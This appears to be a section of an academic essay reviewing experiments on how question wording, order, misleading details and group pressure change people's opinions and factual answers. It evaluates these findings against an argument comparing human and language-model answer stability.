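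## Why people's opinions change with wording, order and repetition

The best-known experiments on question wording asked people for their opinions, so there are no correct answers to check the responses against. These experiments are the obvious place to look for human answers that change as easily as a language model's, but they support the parity argument only if there was something for the people who changed their answers to know.

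### Three classic experiments

In 1941, Rugg reported that 62 per cent of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them (recounted in Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*). So at least 16 per cent of people had an answer that depended on the verb. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. This seems plausible, because although refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, someone who dislikes such speeches may want to withhold approval without calling for a ban.

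A 1948 experiment by Hyman and Sheatsley found a large order effect, which is a change in answers caused by the order of questions or answer options. When the question came first, 37 per cent of Americans said that the United States should let in communist reporters to send news home. The figure was 73 per cent among those first asked whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the difference to a norm of evenhandedness. Most people wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and after saying so they found it harder to refuse Russian reporters the same access.

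If this explanation is right, the effect should be large only when people feel very differently about the two sides and have not already thought about fairness. Schuman and Presser found a considerably smaller effect when they repeated the experiment in 1980. Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions, about whether businesses and labour unions should be able to contribute to political campaigns. In 1947, 14 per cent of Americans approved of business contributions when that question came first, and 24 per cent when it followed the question about unions. In surveys between 2013 and 2015, the increase was only about 4 to 6 percentage points in the four countries where people still favoured the unions, including the United States. Education made no difference to the size of the effect, although less educated people might seem more likely to need the reminder about fairness.

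In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, participants chose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both options saved 200 people on average. Most participants preferred the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. They also argued that no theory of rational choice could accurately describe these choices, since a rational person would choose the same way whatever the wording.

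All three effects replicated consistently when Klein and colleagues retested them in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, replacing the Soviet Union with North Korea for Americans. The study tested 13 effects in total, and ten replicated consistently.

### Different answers to the same question

People also change their political opinions when the wording stays the same. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. He estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same position after two years.

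People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as accurately as their answers in the second did. If some of these people had changed their minds for good reasons, the first interview should have been a worse predictor than the second, because real changes of mind build up over time. Converse could find only one believable explanation, his "black and white" model, in which some people have an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random.

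Suppose 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 70 choose between two answers at random each time they are asked. About 35 of the 70 will give the same answer twice by luck, so 65 in 100 will seem consistent. After four years the figure will still be 65, because the 70 will still be answering at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a few people who really had changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians have fought over for years.

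In 1975 Christopher Achen blamed the questions instead. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, he and others argued that people's underlying attitudes are very stable, but survey questions are so vague that people struggle to translate their attitudes into answers. For example, someone who wants more spending on schools and less on everything else may not know where to put themselves on a seven-point scale of support for government services.

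Converse had already considered whether his questions were bad. He found that people who had brought up a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews answered the corresponding question much more consistently than others did. This is good evidence against blaming the wording alone, though people who follow an issue may also be better at guessing what a vague question means. Zaller and Feldman objected that Achen's side attributed half or more of the variation in typical answers to measurement error without explaining what the error consisted of.

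Their own example comes from interviews in January and June 1980. Only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times to questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, and about 30 per cent could have done so by chance. Much of this instability came from people moving to or from a middle position or "unsure". About 13 per cent of all respondents switched sides on Russia and 10 per cent on government services. These rates are close to the 14 per cent of moral judgments that reversed after about a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest. Among respondents who took a side in both interviews, roughly 24 per cent switched on Russia and 20 per cent on government services.

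### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who, in one interview, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher seems to have had two strong opinions and to have thought of a different one each time. It is hard to believe that the teacher had no opinions or had misunderstood the question.

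Zaller and Feldman's theory generalises from such cases. They assume that most people have reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of most issues. People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at the time. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently.

In their illustration, 80 per cent of a person's considerations favour the liberal side of an issue. If the person answers from the first consideration that comes to mind, they will give the liberal answer 80 per cent of the time. They will give different answers in two interviews 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), although their views have not changed. So the person has a stable leaning, as Achen's side held, but no single fixed opinion behind their answers.

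The same process can produce order effects. Suppose a person thinks of three considerations, each drawn at random, and goes with the majority. If a share *p* of their considerations favour a proposal, the chance that they support it is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Now suppose an earlier question has reminded them of a consideration against it, which takes one of the three places. They will support the proposal only if both of the others favour it, which has probability *p*².

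| Considerations in favour | Chance of supporting the proposal | Chance of a different answer next time | Chance of support after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 60% | 65% | 46% | 36% |

If the person with an 80 per cent leaning thinks of three considerations instead of one, their chance of changing sides falls from 32 to 19 per cent. But if someone's considerations are fairly evenly balanced, a single reminder is enough to move them from usually supporting the proposal to usually opposing it. It has no effect on someone whose considerations all point the same way. Zaller and Feldman cite a study by Tourangeau and colleagues that found roughly this pattern. Earlier questions changed support by 4 to 36 percentage points, averaging 19, among people who had mixed feelings about an issue but thought it important, and had no effect on everyone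 else.

To test the theory more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey in which people answered policy questions and then described what had gone through their minds as they answered. The same people answered the questions again a month later. Among people whose remarks all favoured one side, 87 to 96 per cent gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among people whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50 to 59 per cent did, though there were only 7 to 11 such people for each issue. People may also have invented reasons to fit the answer they had just given. When other participants described their thoughts before answering, the relationship between one-sided remarks and stable answers was weaker.

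The remarks predicted stable answers only when Zaller and Feldman combined both interviews. Someone whose remarks in a single interview all favored one side was hardly more likely than anyone else to give the same answer a month later. The teacher, for example, showed no sign of conflict in either interview. People therefore often can't tell how easily they would have answered differently, and even an answer they give confidently may change easily.

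In a later reassessment of his 1992 book, Zaller accepted that its model overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape. The model still explains much more than Converse's idea that some people answer as if tossing a coin, or Achen's idea that vague questions make answers unstable, because it accounts for both order effects and instability.

### What people learn from the wording

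People may also be sensible to change their answer when a question is asked differently. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. They call descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them, and argue that framing effects are evidence of irrationality only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

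Two descriptions of the same facts often convey different information. People allocate more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the corresponding failure rate. Sher and McKenzie's overview, *Framing Effects*, explains that speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them, so a listener who hears it learns something about the speaker's opinion. Similarly, people rate minced beef more highly if the label says "75% lean" than if it says "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the traditional explanation, that "lean" has nicer associations, with the possibility that "75% lean" implies that most beef is less lean and "25% fat" implies that most beef is less fatty.

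If people are drawing inferences from the wording, they should stop when they have reason to distrust the speaker. Lim Leong's 2018 poster describes an experiment that tested this by making speakers and listeners compete. The speakers no longer chose their descriptions in the usual informative way, and the listeners no longer drew different conclusions from them. This is hard to explain if "lean" just has nicer associations, because those would presumably survive the competition. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further in a review of framing research, treating framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things.

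That seems too generous to the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie left open whether their explanation extends to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. David Mandel has proposed another defence, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option would really be better than the gamble in one version and worse in the other. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave people two such problems in a row, one about lives saved and one about deaths, and the wording had a smaller effect in the second. If the words alone had determined how people understood the options, the effect should have been about the same in both.

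An earlier question can also change how people interpret the next one. In a 1979 survey that Stark and colleagues describe, 61 per cent of Americans thought that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. The figure was only 48 per cent among people who had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. They may have assumed that the second question was about women whose baby was not likely to have such a defect, and so answered a different question. However, when Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Wanting no more children may instead have seemed a weaker reason when compared with a serious defect.

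An equivalent rewording can still hint at the correct answer, which matters for the safety condition. Someone who rates the beef lower after reading "25% fat" has slightly different evidence from someone who reads "75% lean", so their judgments do not have quite the same basis. The case is therefore a poor example of a belief that could easily have been false. This explanation doesn't apply to the teacher, who answered the same question twice.

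### Experts and stable intuitions

If wording and order affected only people who had never thought about an issue, they should not affect experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read two trolley problems, then a version of the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown.

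In the first disaster problem they read, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent when they were described in terms of lives saved. For the others, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. At least 47 per cent of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other description first, compared with at least 40 per cent of the others. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the philosophers showed no sign of doing better.

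The philosophers did no better than other participants on the trolley problems either. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it towards one person, and pushing someone into its path. Across both groups, 24 per cent rated the two acts as morally equivalent if they read about the diversion first, and 45 per cent if they read about the push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found in 2012 that order affected philosophers' judgments of several types of dilemma at least as much as other people's. In that study, order also seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The 2015 study did not reproduce this second effect, so the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes their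 judgments of particular cases.

Asking participants to reflect did not reduce the effects of order and wording. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took almost twice as long as the rest but were affected just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems or already had a stable opinion about them, and these people were clearly not answering at random about questions that meant nothing to them. Those groups were small, though, so a modest benefit from expertise or a stable opinion could have gone unnoticed.

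Knobe (2025) offers an explanation that fits this persistence in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. Psychologists used to group framing effects with social priming, in which incidental things like a dirty desk or a picture of money supposedly change people's judgments. Both seemed to show that judgment is radically unstable. But many of the priming results failed to replicate. In Klein and colleagues' project, for example, seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and pictures of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system, while the three classic wording and order effects did replicate.

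Knobe concludes that framing effects do not come from instability. When he thinks about the disease problem, he finds it intuitive that the certain option is right when the outcomes are described as lives saved, that the gamble is right when they are described as deaths, and that the right answer must be the same either way. These intuitions contradict each other, but he can have all three at once, and each may be stable. He compares them to a visual illusion that persists after someone knows it is an illusion.

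This is probably right about the intuitions, but people's final answers are less stable. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, choices in the second problem moved towards those typical of people who read the opposite description first. Knobe could reply that the participants noticed the cases were alike and tried to be consistent. His explanation is also compatible with Zaller and Feldman's, because a person could have a stable set of conflicting considerations and still think of different ones on different days.

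People's answers would be no safer if their intuitions were stable. Someone who always prefers the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and always prefers the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, is much like a language model with random sampling switched off. Each gives the same answer every time to the same wording, but a different answer when the wording changes. If the choice has a correct answer, the person must be wrong under one of the wordings.

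### When a changed answer shows a lack of knowledge

A changed answer counts against knowledge only if the person had a belief that could be true or false. On Converse's account, many of the people who changed sides had no belief to assess for safety. On Achen's account, they had stable beliefs but reported them badly, so their changed answers reflect measurement error and don't count against the beliefs.

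Zaller and Feldman's account is more troubling, because it implies that people form many of their opinions on the spot and could easily have formed different ones. If there is a fact about how much the government should spend, then the teacher's view was unsafe. But hardly anyone would have said that the teacher knew that spending should rise. The teacher may have known that schools were short of money, and there is no reason to think that this belief had changed a month later, when it no longer came to mind.

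It is not clear that the disease problem tests knowledge of any fact. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so the choice depends mostly on how much risk someone will accept with other people's lives. A person who chooses differently in the two versions is inconsistent, and may well be irrational, but has not lost any knowledge by reading the word "die".

The trolley problems are a better case for the parity argument, since many philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers. If they do, the order effects suggest that many people's verdicts are unsafe, including those of experts. However, the parity argument also requires that people know the answers, and defenders of the safety condition can deny that most people know whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley. This is much more plausible than denying that people know the capital of Germany,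 because philosophers have disagreed about trolley cases for decades.

The opinion experiments therefore give the parity argument less support than their large percentages suggest, but they do give a reason to suspect that factual answers might be fragile too. Zaller and Feldman based their theory partly on research showing that people can retrieve only a fraction of what they remember at any one time, and there is no obvious reason this would apply only to politics. Someone may know a fact and still answer wrongly because the question's wording brought something else to mind.

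## When wording changes people's answers to factual questions

Rewording a factual question can turn a person's correct answer into a wrong one, which is the kind of change the parity argument depends on. But people give wrong answers for many reasons, and only some involve a wrong belief. Someone may misread the question, take it to be about something slightly different, or know the answer and go along with a mistaken group anyway. We can't learn much about what a person knows from a changed answer until we have some idea what caused the change.

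### Misread questions

In November 1992 the Roper Organization, an American polling company, asked 992 adults whether it seemed possible or impossible to them "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Twenty-two per cent said it seemed possible, and another 12 per cent didn't know. The figures caused widespread alarm when the American Jewish Committee, which had commissioned the survey, released them in April 1993. But anyone who was sure that the Holocaust happened had to say it was impossible that it never happened, and this double negative apparently confused many people. Burns Roper, the company's chairman, eventually disowned the question, according to JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994).

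Gallup, a rival company, tested the explanation in January 1994 by splitting its sample (Roanoke Times, 1994). Half of the respondents got Roper's question, and 33 per cent of them said "possible". The other half were asked more plainly, "Do you doubt that the Holocaust actually happened, or not?" Only 9 per cent of them expressed doubt, and 4 per cent were unsure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*, Gallup then asked both halves the same follow-up question to gauge how serious the doubts were. Fewer than 3 per cent of respondents said that the Holocaust definitely or probably did not happen.

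That further question is the most useful part of the test, because it followed up the very people who had just read the double negative. Even if everyone who denied the Holocaust had been in that half of the sample, they would have made up less than 6 per cent of it. So most of the 33 per cent did not stand by what they seemed to have said. (Strictly, someone can think a thing possible but very unlikely, so not all of them contradicted themselves.)

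Roper also repeated its own survey in March 1994, with 991 adults and a new question. It asked whether it seemed possible to people that the extermination never happened or whether they felt "certain that it happened". JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994) reports that 1.1 per cent said "possible", 8 per cent were not sure, and 91 per cent were certain, up from 65 per cent in 1992. Gallup's test is better evidence about wording, since more than a year passed between Roper's two surveys. During that time, Holocaust museums opened in Washington and Los Angeles and *Schindler's List* came out, though it is hard to believe that these events reduced doubt from 22 per cent to 1.

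The double negative confused some groups more than others. When pollsters used the question in Britain, France and Germany, only 5 to 8 per cent of people gave the answer that had caused the alarm. Translation may have made the question clearer in France and Germany, but presumably not in Britain. Using the same wording, Roper got 22 per cent and Gallup got 33 per cent, perhaps because Roper's respondents had already answered 15 questions that made the subject clear.

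Most of the people confused by the double negative seem to have still believed that the Holocaust happened, but given an answer they did not mean. A smaller group had no firm belief to report. In the 1992 survey, 38 per cent of adults could not correctly explain what "the Holocaust" referred to, and in 1994 many of those who expressed uncertainty did not know basic facts about it.

### Different questions in similar words

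The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes a true-or-false test of scientific knowledge. One of its statements is that present-day humans evolved from earlier animals, and another is that a huge explosion started the universe. In 2012 about half of the respondents got these statements alone, and the other half got them prefaced with "according to the theory of evolution" and "according to astronomers" respectively. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that the prefaces raised correct answers from 48 to 72 per cent on evolution and from 39 to 60 per cent on the Big Bang. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) lists about 1,150 respondents for the versions without a preface, so chance cannot explain gaps of more than 20 points.

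Adding "according to the theory of evolution" changes the question, however. The prefaced statement that humans developed from earlier animals is true even if the theory is false, because it only describes what the theory says. A creationist who knows what the theory says but rejects it can therefore consistently answer "true" with the preface and "false" without it.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their views on science, found good evidence that many people are in this position. In its sample of 2,000 Americans, 55 per cent called the plain evolution statement true and 81 per cent called the prefaced one true. Fairly secular people were more likely to accept the plain statement if they understood more science. More religious people who understood more science were no more likely to accept it, and if anything were less likely. With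 the preface, people in both groups were more likely to answer correctly if they understood more science. Religious people who know a lot of science seem to have taken the plain statement as a question about their own convictions.

The preface could also be a hint. Someone who knows nothing about cosmology may guess that a statement beginning "according to astronomers" is true. The National Science Board, which publishes the survey's results, raised this possibility and looked at how well each wording predicted people's scores on nine other science questions. People who got the prefaced evolution statement right scored about 1.7 points higher on those questions than people who got it wrong, compared with 1.1 points for the plain statement. For the Big Bang, the figures were 1.7 and 1.3 (*Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions*, 2018). A correct answer was therefore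 a better sign of knowledge with the preface than without it. It should have been a worse sign if the preface had mostly helped people who knew nothing, though some people may still have taken the hint.

Changing the animal had a similar effect. In 2016, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that elephants descended from earlier species, while 52 per cent agreed that humans had, according to the National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018). Here, too, a person can accept the claim about elephants and reject the one about humans without contradiction.

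Wording can affect groups in opposite ways that cancel out in the overall result. Pew Research Center (2019), an American polling organisation, describes a 2013 test in which it asked some people whether "humans and other living things" had evolved and others whether "animals and other living things" had. Overall, 60 per cent said yes for humans and 63 per cent for animals, but white evangelical Protestants were 14 points more likely to say yes for animals, and white mainline Protestants were 12 points less likely to.

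The results of Pew's 2018 experiment are harder to explain as a change of subject. Half of the respondents first chose between two positions, that humans evolved or that they had always existed in their present form. Only those who chose evolution could then say whether God had guided it. The other half saw all three positions at once. In the first group, 31 per cent said that humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 18 per cent in the second. Whether humans evolved is the same question in both formats, and people who believe that God guided evolution should have said so in either.

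Pew suspects that some religious people avoid the evolution answer when it seems to put them on the secular side of a dispute. If so, they believed in evolution all along. But some may never have considered that God could have guided evolution until they saw it as an option, in which case the format changed what they thought. In 2006 Pew asked half of its respondents about God before asking about evolution, and this made no difference to their answers, so giving people a chance to affirm their faith is not enough by itself to change what they say.

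The General Social Survey also produced a less contentious example. In 2008, 1,506 respondents judged whether the father's gene decides a baby's sex, which is true, and the other 515 judged whether the mother's gene does, which is false. Sixty-two per cent were right about the father and 72 per cent about the mother. Anyone who knows the biology should get either version right, so the difference probably comes from people who were right by luck. For example, someone who thinks that both parents' genes decide would answer "false" to either version, and so be right about the mother without knowing the fact.

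### Overlooked errors

When people read "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most of them answer "two". In the Bible, Noah built the ark, and most people who make this mistake know that. Erickson and Mattson first reported the effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. Across four such questions, people overlooked the error 52 per cent of the time despite knowing the relevant fact. Hardly anyone overlooks the error if Nixon replaces Moses in the question, because Nixon has too little in common with Noah.

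Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. In their second experiment, 200 Americans answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained an error. The options always included one saying that the question couldn't be answered in this form, and the instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer. Afterwards, participants answered an open question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. When they knew the fact, they overlooked the error 52 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when facts they didn't know were included.

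Paying for accuracy reduced the illusion slightly in an experiment with 315 students. Those who gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one overlooked an average of 8.1 out of 20 errors, compared with 9.6 among those with no money at stake. So carelessness explains some of the illusion, but probably not much. The usual explanation is that people compare only part of a question with what they remember. "Moses", "animals" and "ark" are close enough to the story of Noah to bring that story and the answer to mind.

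That way of answering usually works well, because most questions do not contain errors, but it seems hard to switch off. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions with errors in both subjects, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students caught more errors in their own subject but still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined, so knowing a fact well does not guarantee recalling it when needed.

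*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that hard-to-read type makes people less likely to fall for the Moses question, presumably because they distrust the first answer that comes to mind. But it also makes them less likely to answer correctly when the question is about Noah. A correct answer can therefore depend on the typeface, which is a smaller change than any paraphrase.

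The Moses question is not equivalent to the Noah question, since "two" is the right answer only to the Noah question. People who answer "two" to the Moses question usually know about Noah but fail to use that knowledge, and they don't usually come to believe that Moses built the ark. However, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who missed an error were more likely to repeat it later when answering a general-knowledge question, even if they had known the right answer beforehand. This suggests that experiments like Speckmann and Unkelbach's underestimate the illusion, because they test people's knowledge after the misleading questions, when some people may get facts wrong that they knew before.

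### Altered memories and estimates

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students short films of car crashes. They asked some of the students "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" and replaced "hit" with another verb for the rest. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted", according to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*.

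The verb may have changed how people remembered the crash, or it may only have nudged them towards a higher or lower number when they were unsure. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to find out which. After 150 students watched a crash, 50 answered the speed question worded with "smashed", 50 answered it worded with "hit", and 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third.

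The second experiment makes it unlikely that the verb affected only the choice of a number, though it doesn't prove that anyone's memory of the film changed. A student who couldn't remember any glass may have remembered a bad crash, partly because the experimenter had said "smashed", and concluded that there must have been some. That would be a sensible inference from a misleading description, much like the one Sher and McKenzie's shoppers draw from "75% lean". Either way, the student came to believe something false because of one verb, whereas with the Holocaust question people mostly believed the same thing before and after.

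The evidence behind this famous experiment is surprisingly thin. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat it. In 2017, Goldschmied and colleagues showed people a collision in a sports match and found that the wording of the question had no effect. They had changed both the event and the setting, so their result does not show that the original was a fluke. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes a new replication in preparation, for which even basic choices, such as how fast the cars should go, have proved difficult.

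The more general finding, that misleading information after an event can change what people report about it, has stronger support. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues describe it as robust but say that researchers still disagree about how it works. To replicate a 1978 experiment, they showed people a car accident staged in a video game and later gave them statements from a supposed fellow witness. That is a stronger intervention than changing a verb, so even a large effect would not show that the choice of verb matters.

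Loftus and Palmer's participants also had little knowledge of the cars' speeds to begin with. The researchers knew the real speeds of some of the staged crashes, which ranged from 20 to 40 miles per hour, and participants' average estimates were between 36 and 40 whatever the actual speed. Since participants couldn't tell 20 from 40, they didn't lose any knowledge of the speed when a different verb in the question moved their estimates by 9 miles per hour.

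### Agreement with a group

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which tested group pressure rather than wording, show how easily people give wrong answers to very easy questions. Asch asked college students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each student sat with a group of others who were secretly working for him, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave wrong answers 37 per cent of the time on those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never gave in.

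Most students who gave in probably did not see the lines differently. When Asch let students write their answers down instead of saying them aloud, wrong answers fell to roughly one in eight, which suggests that many of those who gave in had not wanted to stand out. Others told him afterwards that they had decided the group must be right. These students did change their minds, but their new belief had a different basis, as with the language model that switched from Marcelo Viana to Jacob Palis.

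### True claims and false ones

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, ran one of the few experiments that systematically varied the framing of many factual claims. They had built a collection of framings for training models and needed to check that these also affected people. They took 40 claims, 20 true and 20 false, and used a language model to write five more versions of each. For the claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, one version began "It is widely acknowledged that". Others mentioned an unnamed authority, used emotional or sensational language, or associated the claim with prestige. They used a second model to check that the main assertion had stayed the same. Then 120 people each judged 20 claims from memory, making 2,400 judgments.

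The framing affected how often people accepted false claims (*p* = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (*p* = 0.23). Here *p* is the probability of differences at least this large if framing made no difference. If the result holds, it is fairly good news for human knowledge, since it suggests that people who correctly accept a true claim would mostly have accepted it however it was framed. The risk is that framing leads people to accept false claims they would otherwise have rejected.

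This result is weaker than it looks. The effect on false claims was only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and would not be after a standard correction for running two tests. De Lima and colleagues also did not test whether the effect was larger for false claims than for true ones, and one effect can be significant and the other not even when they are about the same size. Each person saw only one version of a claim, so the study could not show whether any individual would change their answer when the wording changed.

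People were also not very good at the task, accepting 70 per cent of the true claims but rejecting only 45 per cent of the false ones. Much of their success with the true claims therefore came from a general habit of saying yes. Someone who says yes to most claims will accept a true one in any framing, even without knowing that it is true.

People who said they knew a topic well were more confident than others and worse at rejecting false claims about it. Someone can have heard of Stevie Ray Vaughan, for example, without knowing where he was born. On familiar topics, people accepted 66 per cent of false claims in the original wording and 78 per cent in the emotional version. De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing effects emerge when people are familiar with a topic. However, they compared each figure with 50 per cent, the rate for random guessing, and not with each other. Acceptance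 was already well above 50 per cent with the original wording, so the comparison mainly shows that people are too ready to believe claims about familiar topics.

### Which changes reach the belief

The bounds on the right-to-wrong rate make several of these experiments comparable. In Gallup's test, about 87 per cent of the people who read the plain question expressed no doubt that the Holocaust happened, and 33 per cent of those who read the double negative said "possible". At most 13 of those 33 points can come from people who would also have expressed doubt or uncertainty in answer to the plain question. So between 20 and 33 points come from the 87 per cent who would have expressed no doubt, which means that 23 to 38 per cent of that group would have given the wrong answer to the double negative. The other ranges come from the same kind of arithmetic, except for the Moses illusion, where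 the researchers measured the rate directly.

| Change | Right before the change | Right answers lost | What probably happened to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Holocaust question becomes a double negative | 87% | 23% to 38% | Unchanged, but people misreported it |
| Evolution statement loses its preface (2012) | 72% | 33% to 72% | Unchanged, because the statements are about different things |
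| One question on evolution becomes two (2018) | About 80% | Roughly 16% to 41% | Unclear |
| "Mother's gene" becomes "father's gene" | 72% | 14% to 53% | Many had no correct belief to lose |
| Noah becomes Moses | Only known facts counted | 52% | Unchanged at first, but sometimes altered later |
| A group gives the wrong answer about a line | Over 99% | About 37% | Mostly unchanged, though some people were persuaded |

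The largest human effects therefore mostly involve people who kept their belief but failed to express it, or who never had the belief. The verbs in Loftus and Palmer's study are the clearest example of wording that gave people a false belief, and the question was one people could barely judge without them.

This weakens premise 3 of the parity argument, that people's correct answers are as easily lost as a model's. If the safety condition concerns beliefs, a person who misreads a double negative has not come close to believing that the Holocaust never happened. But some of Yu and colleagues' paraphrases may also have contained double negatives, and a model that answered one of those wrongly may have misread it too. With people, a follow-up question usually shows whether they misread the original. Gallup asked one, and most of the apparent doubt disappeared. A researcher needs to ask both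 people and models a follow-up question before counting a model's wrong answer as an unsafe belief but a person's as a misreading.

Whether the belief stays the same in the Moses illusion is also less clear than the table suggests. People who answer "two" have the right belief about Noah stored in memory but don't use it when they answer. If knowing a fact means being able to use it when a question requires it, their knowledge is weaker than it looked. It is hard to dismiss this as a problem with poorly learned facts, because Cantor and Marsh found it in graduate students tested on their own subjects.

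### Well-learned and half-known facts

People should change their answers less often on facts that they have learned well. For a rough estimate of how much less, suppose, as in Converse's "black and white" model, that everyone either knows the answer to a true-or-false question or guesses at random. In 2016, 85 per cent of Americans correctly said that the centre of the Earth is very hot. On this assumption, 70 per cent knew it and 15 per cent guessed right. If the survey had asked again, half of the lucky guessers would have been wrong, so about 9 per cent of the correct answers would have been lost. Only 70 per cent correctly said that not all radioactivity is man-made, so the loss on that question would be about 21 per cent. On a question that 98 per cent of people get right, it would be about 1 per cent.

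The calculation simplifies how people answer. Someone with a vague memory, for instance, may be right 70 per cent of the time. But it shows that guessing alone can produce a high flip rate on hard questions. In 2016, 48 per cent of people correctly answered whether electrons are smaller than atoms, fewer than would be expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The survey counts "don't know" as wrong, so some of those 48 per cent may well have known the answer, but the total doesn't show how many.

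The overall results for some of these questions change little over longer periods. Between 1988 and 2018, the share of Americans who said that the Earth goes around the Sun stayed between 71 and 76 per cent. This stability is reassuring about the public as a whole, but it does not show whether individuals kept the same answers, because their changes may have cancelled out.

None of these experiments measured how often people change their answers when a factual question is repeated in the same words. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured such a baseline for moral judgments, and Converse did so for political opinions. Speckmann and Unkelbach came closest for facts, but their second question asked for the correct name where the first had used a wrong one, so it tested whether people knew the fact, not whether they would repeat their answer. An unknown share of the changed answers to factual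 questions may therefore have had nothing to do with wording.

The evidence is thinnest for easy questions about well-known facts, which matter most to the parity argument. Researchers who study wording usually choose questions they expect to cause errors, such as ones with a confusing double negative, a disputed theory or a hidden mistake. The main exception is Asch's line experiment, where the questions were easy and the group caused the errors. Most people who know that Berlin is the capital of Germany would surely say so however the question was worded, unless it was a trick. The human right-to-wrong rate for such facts is therefore probably very low, but these experiments did not measure it because they did not give people ordinary paraphrases of questions that easy.

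## How far language models' factual answers depend on wording

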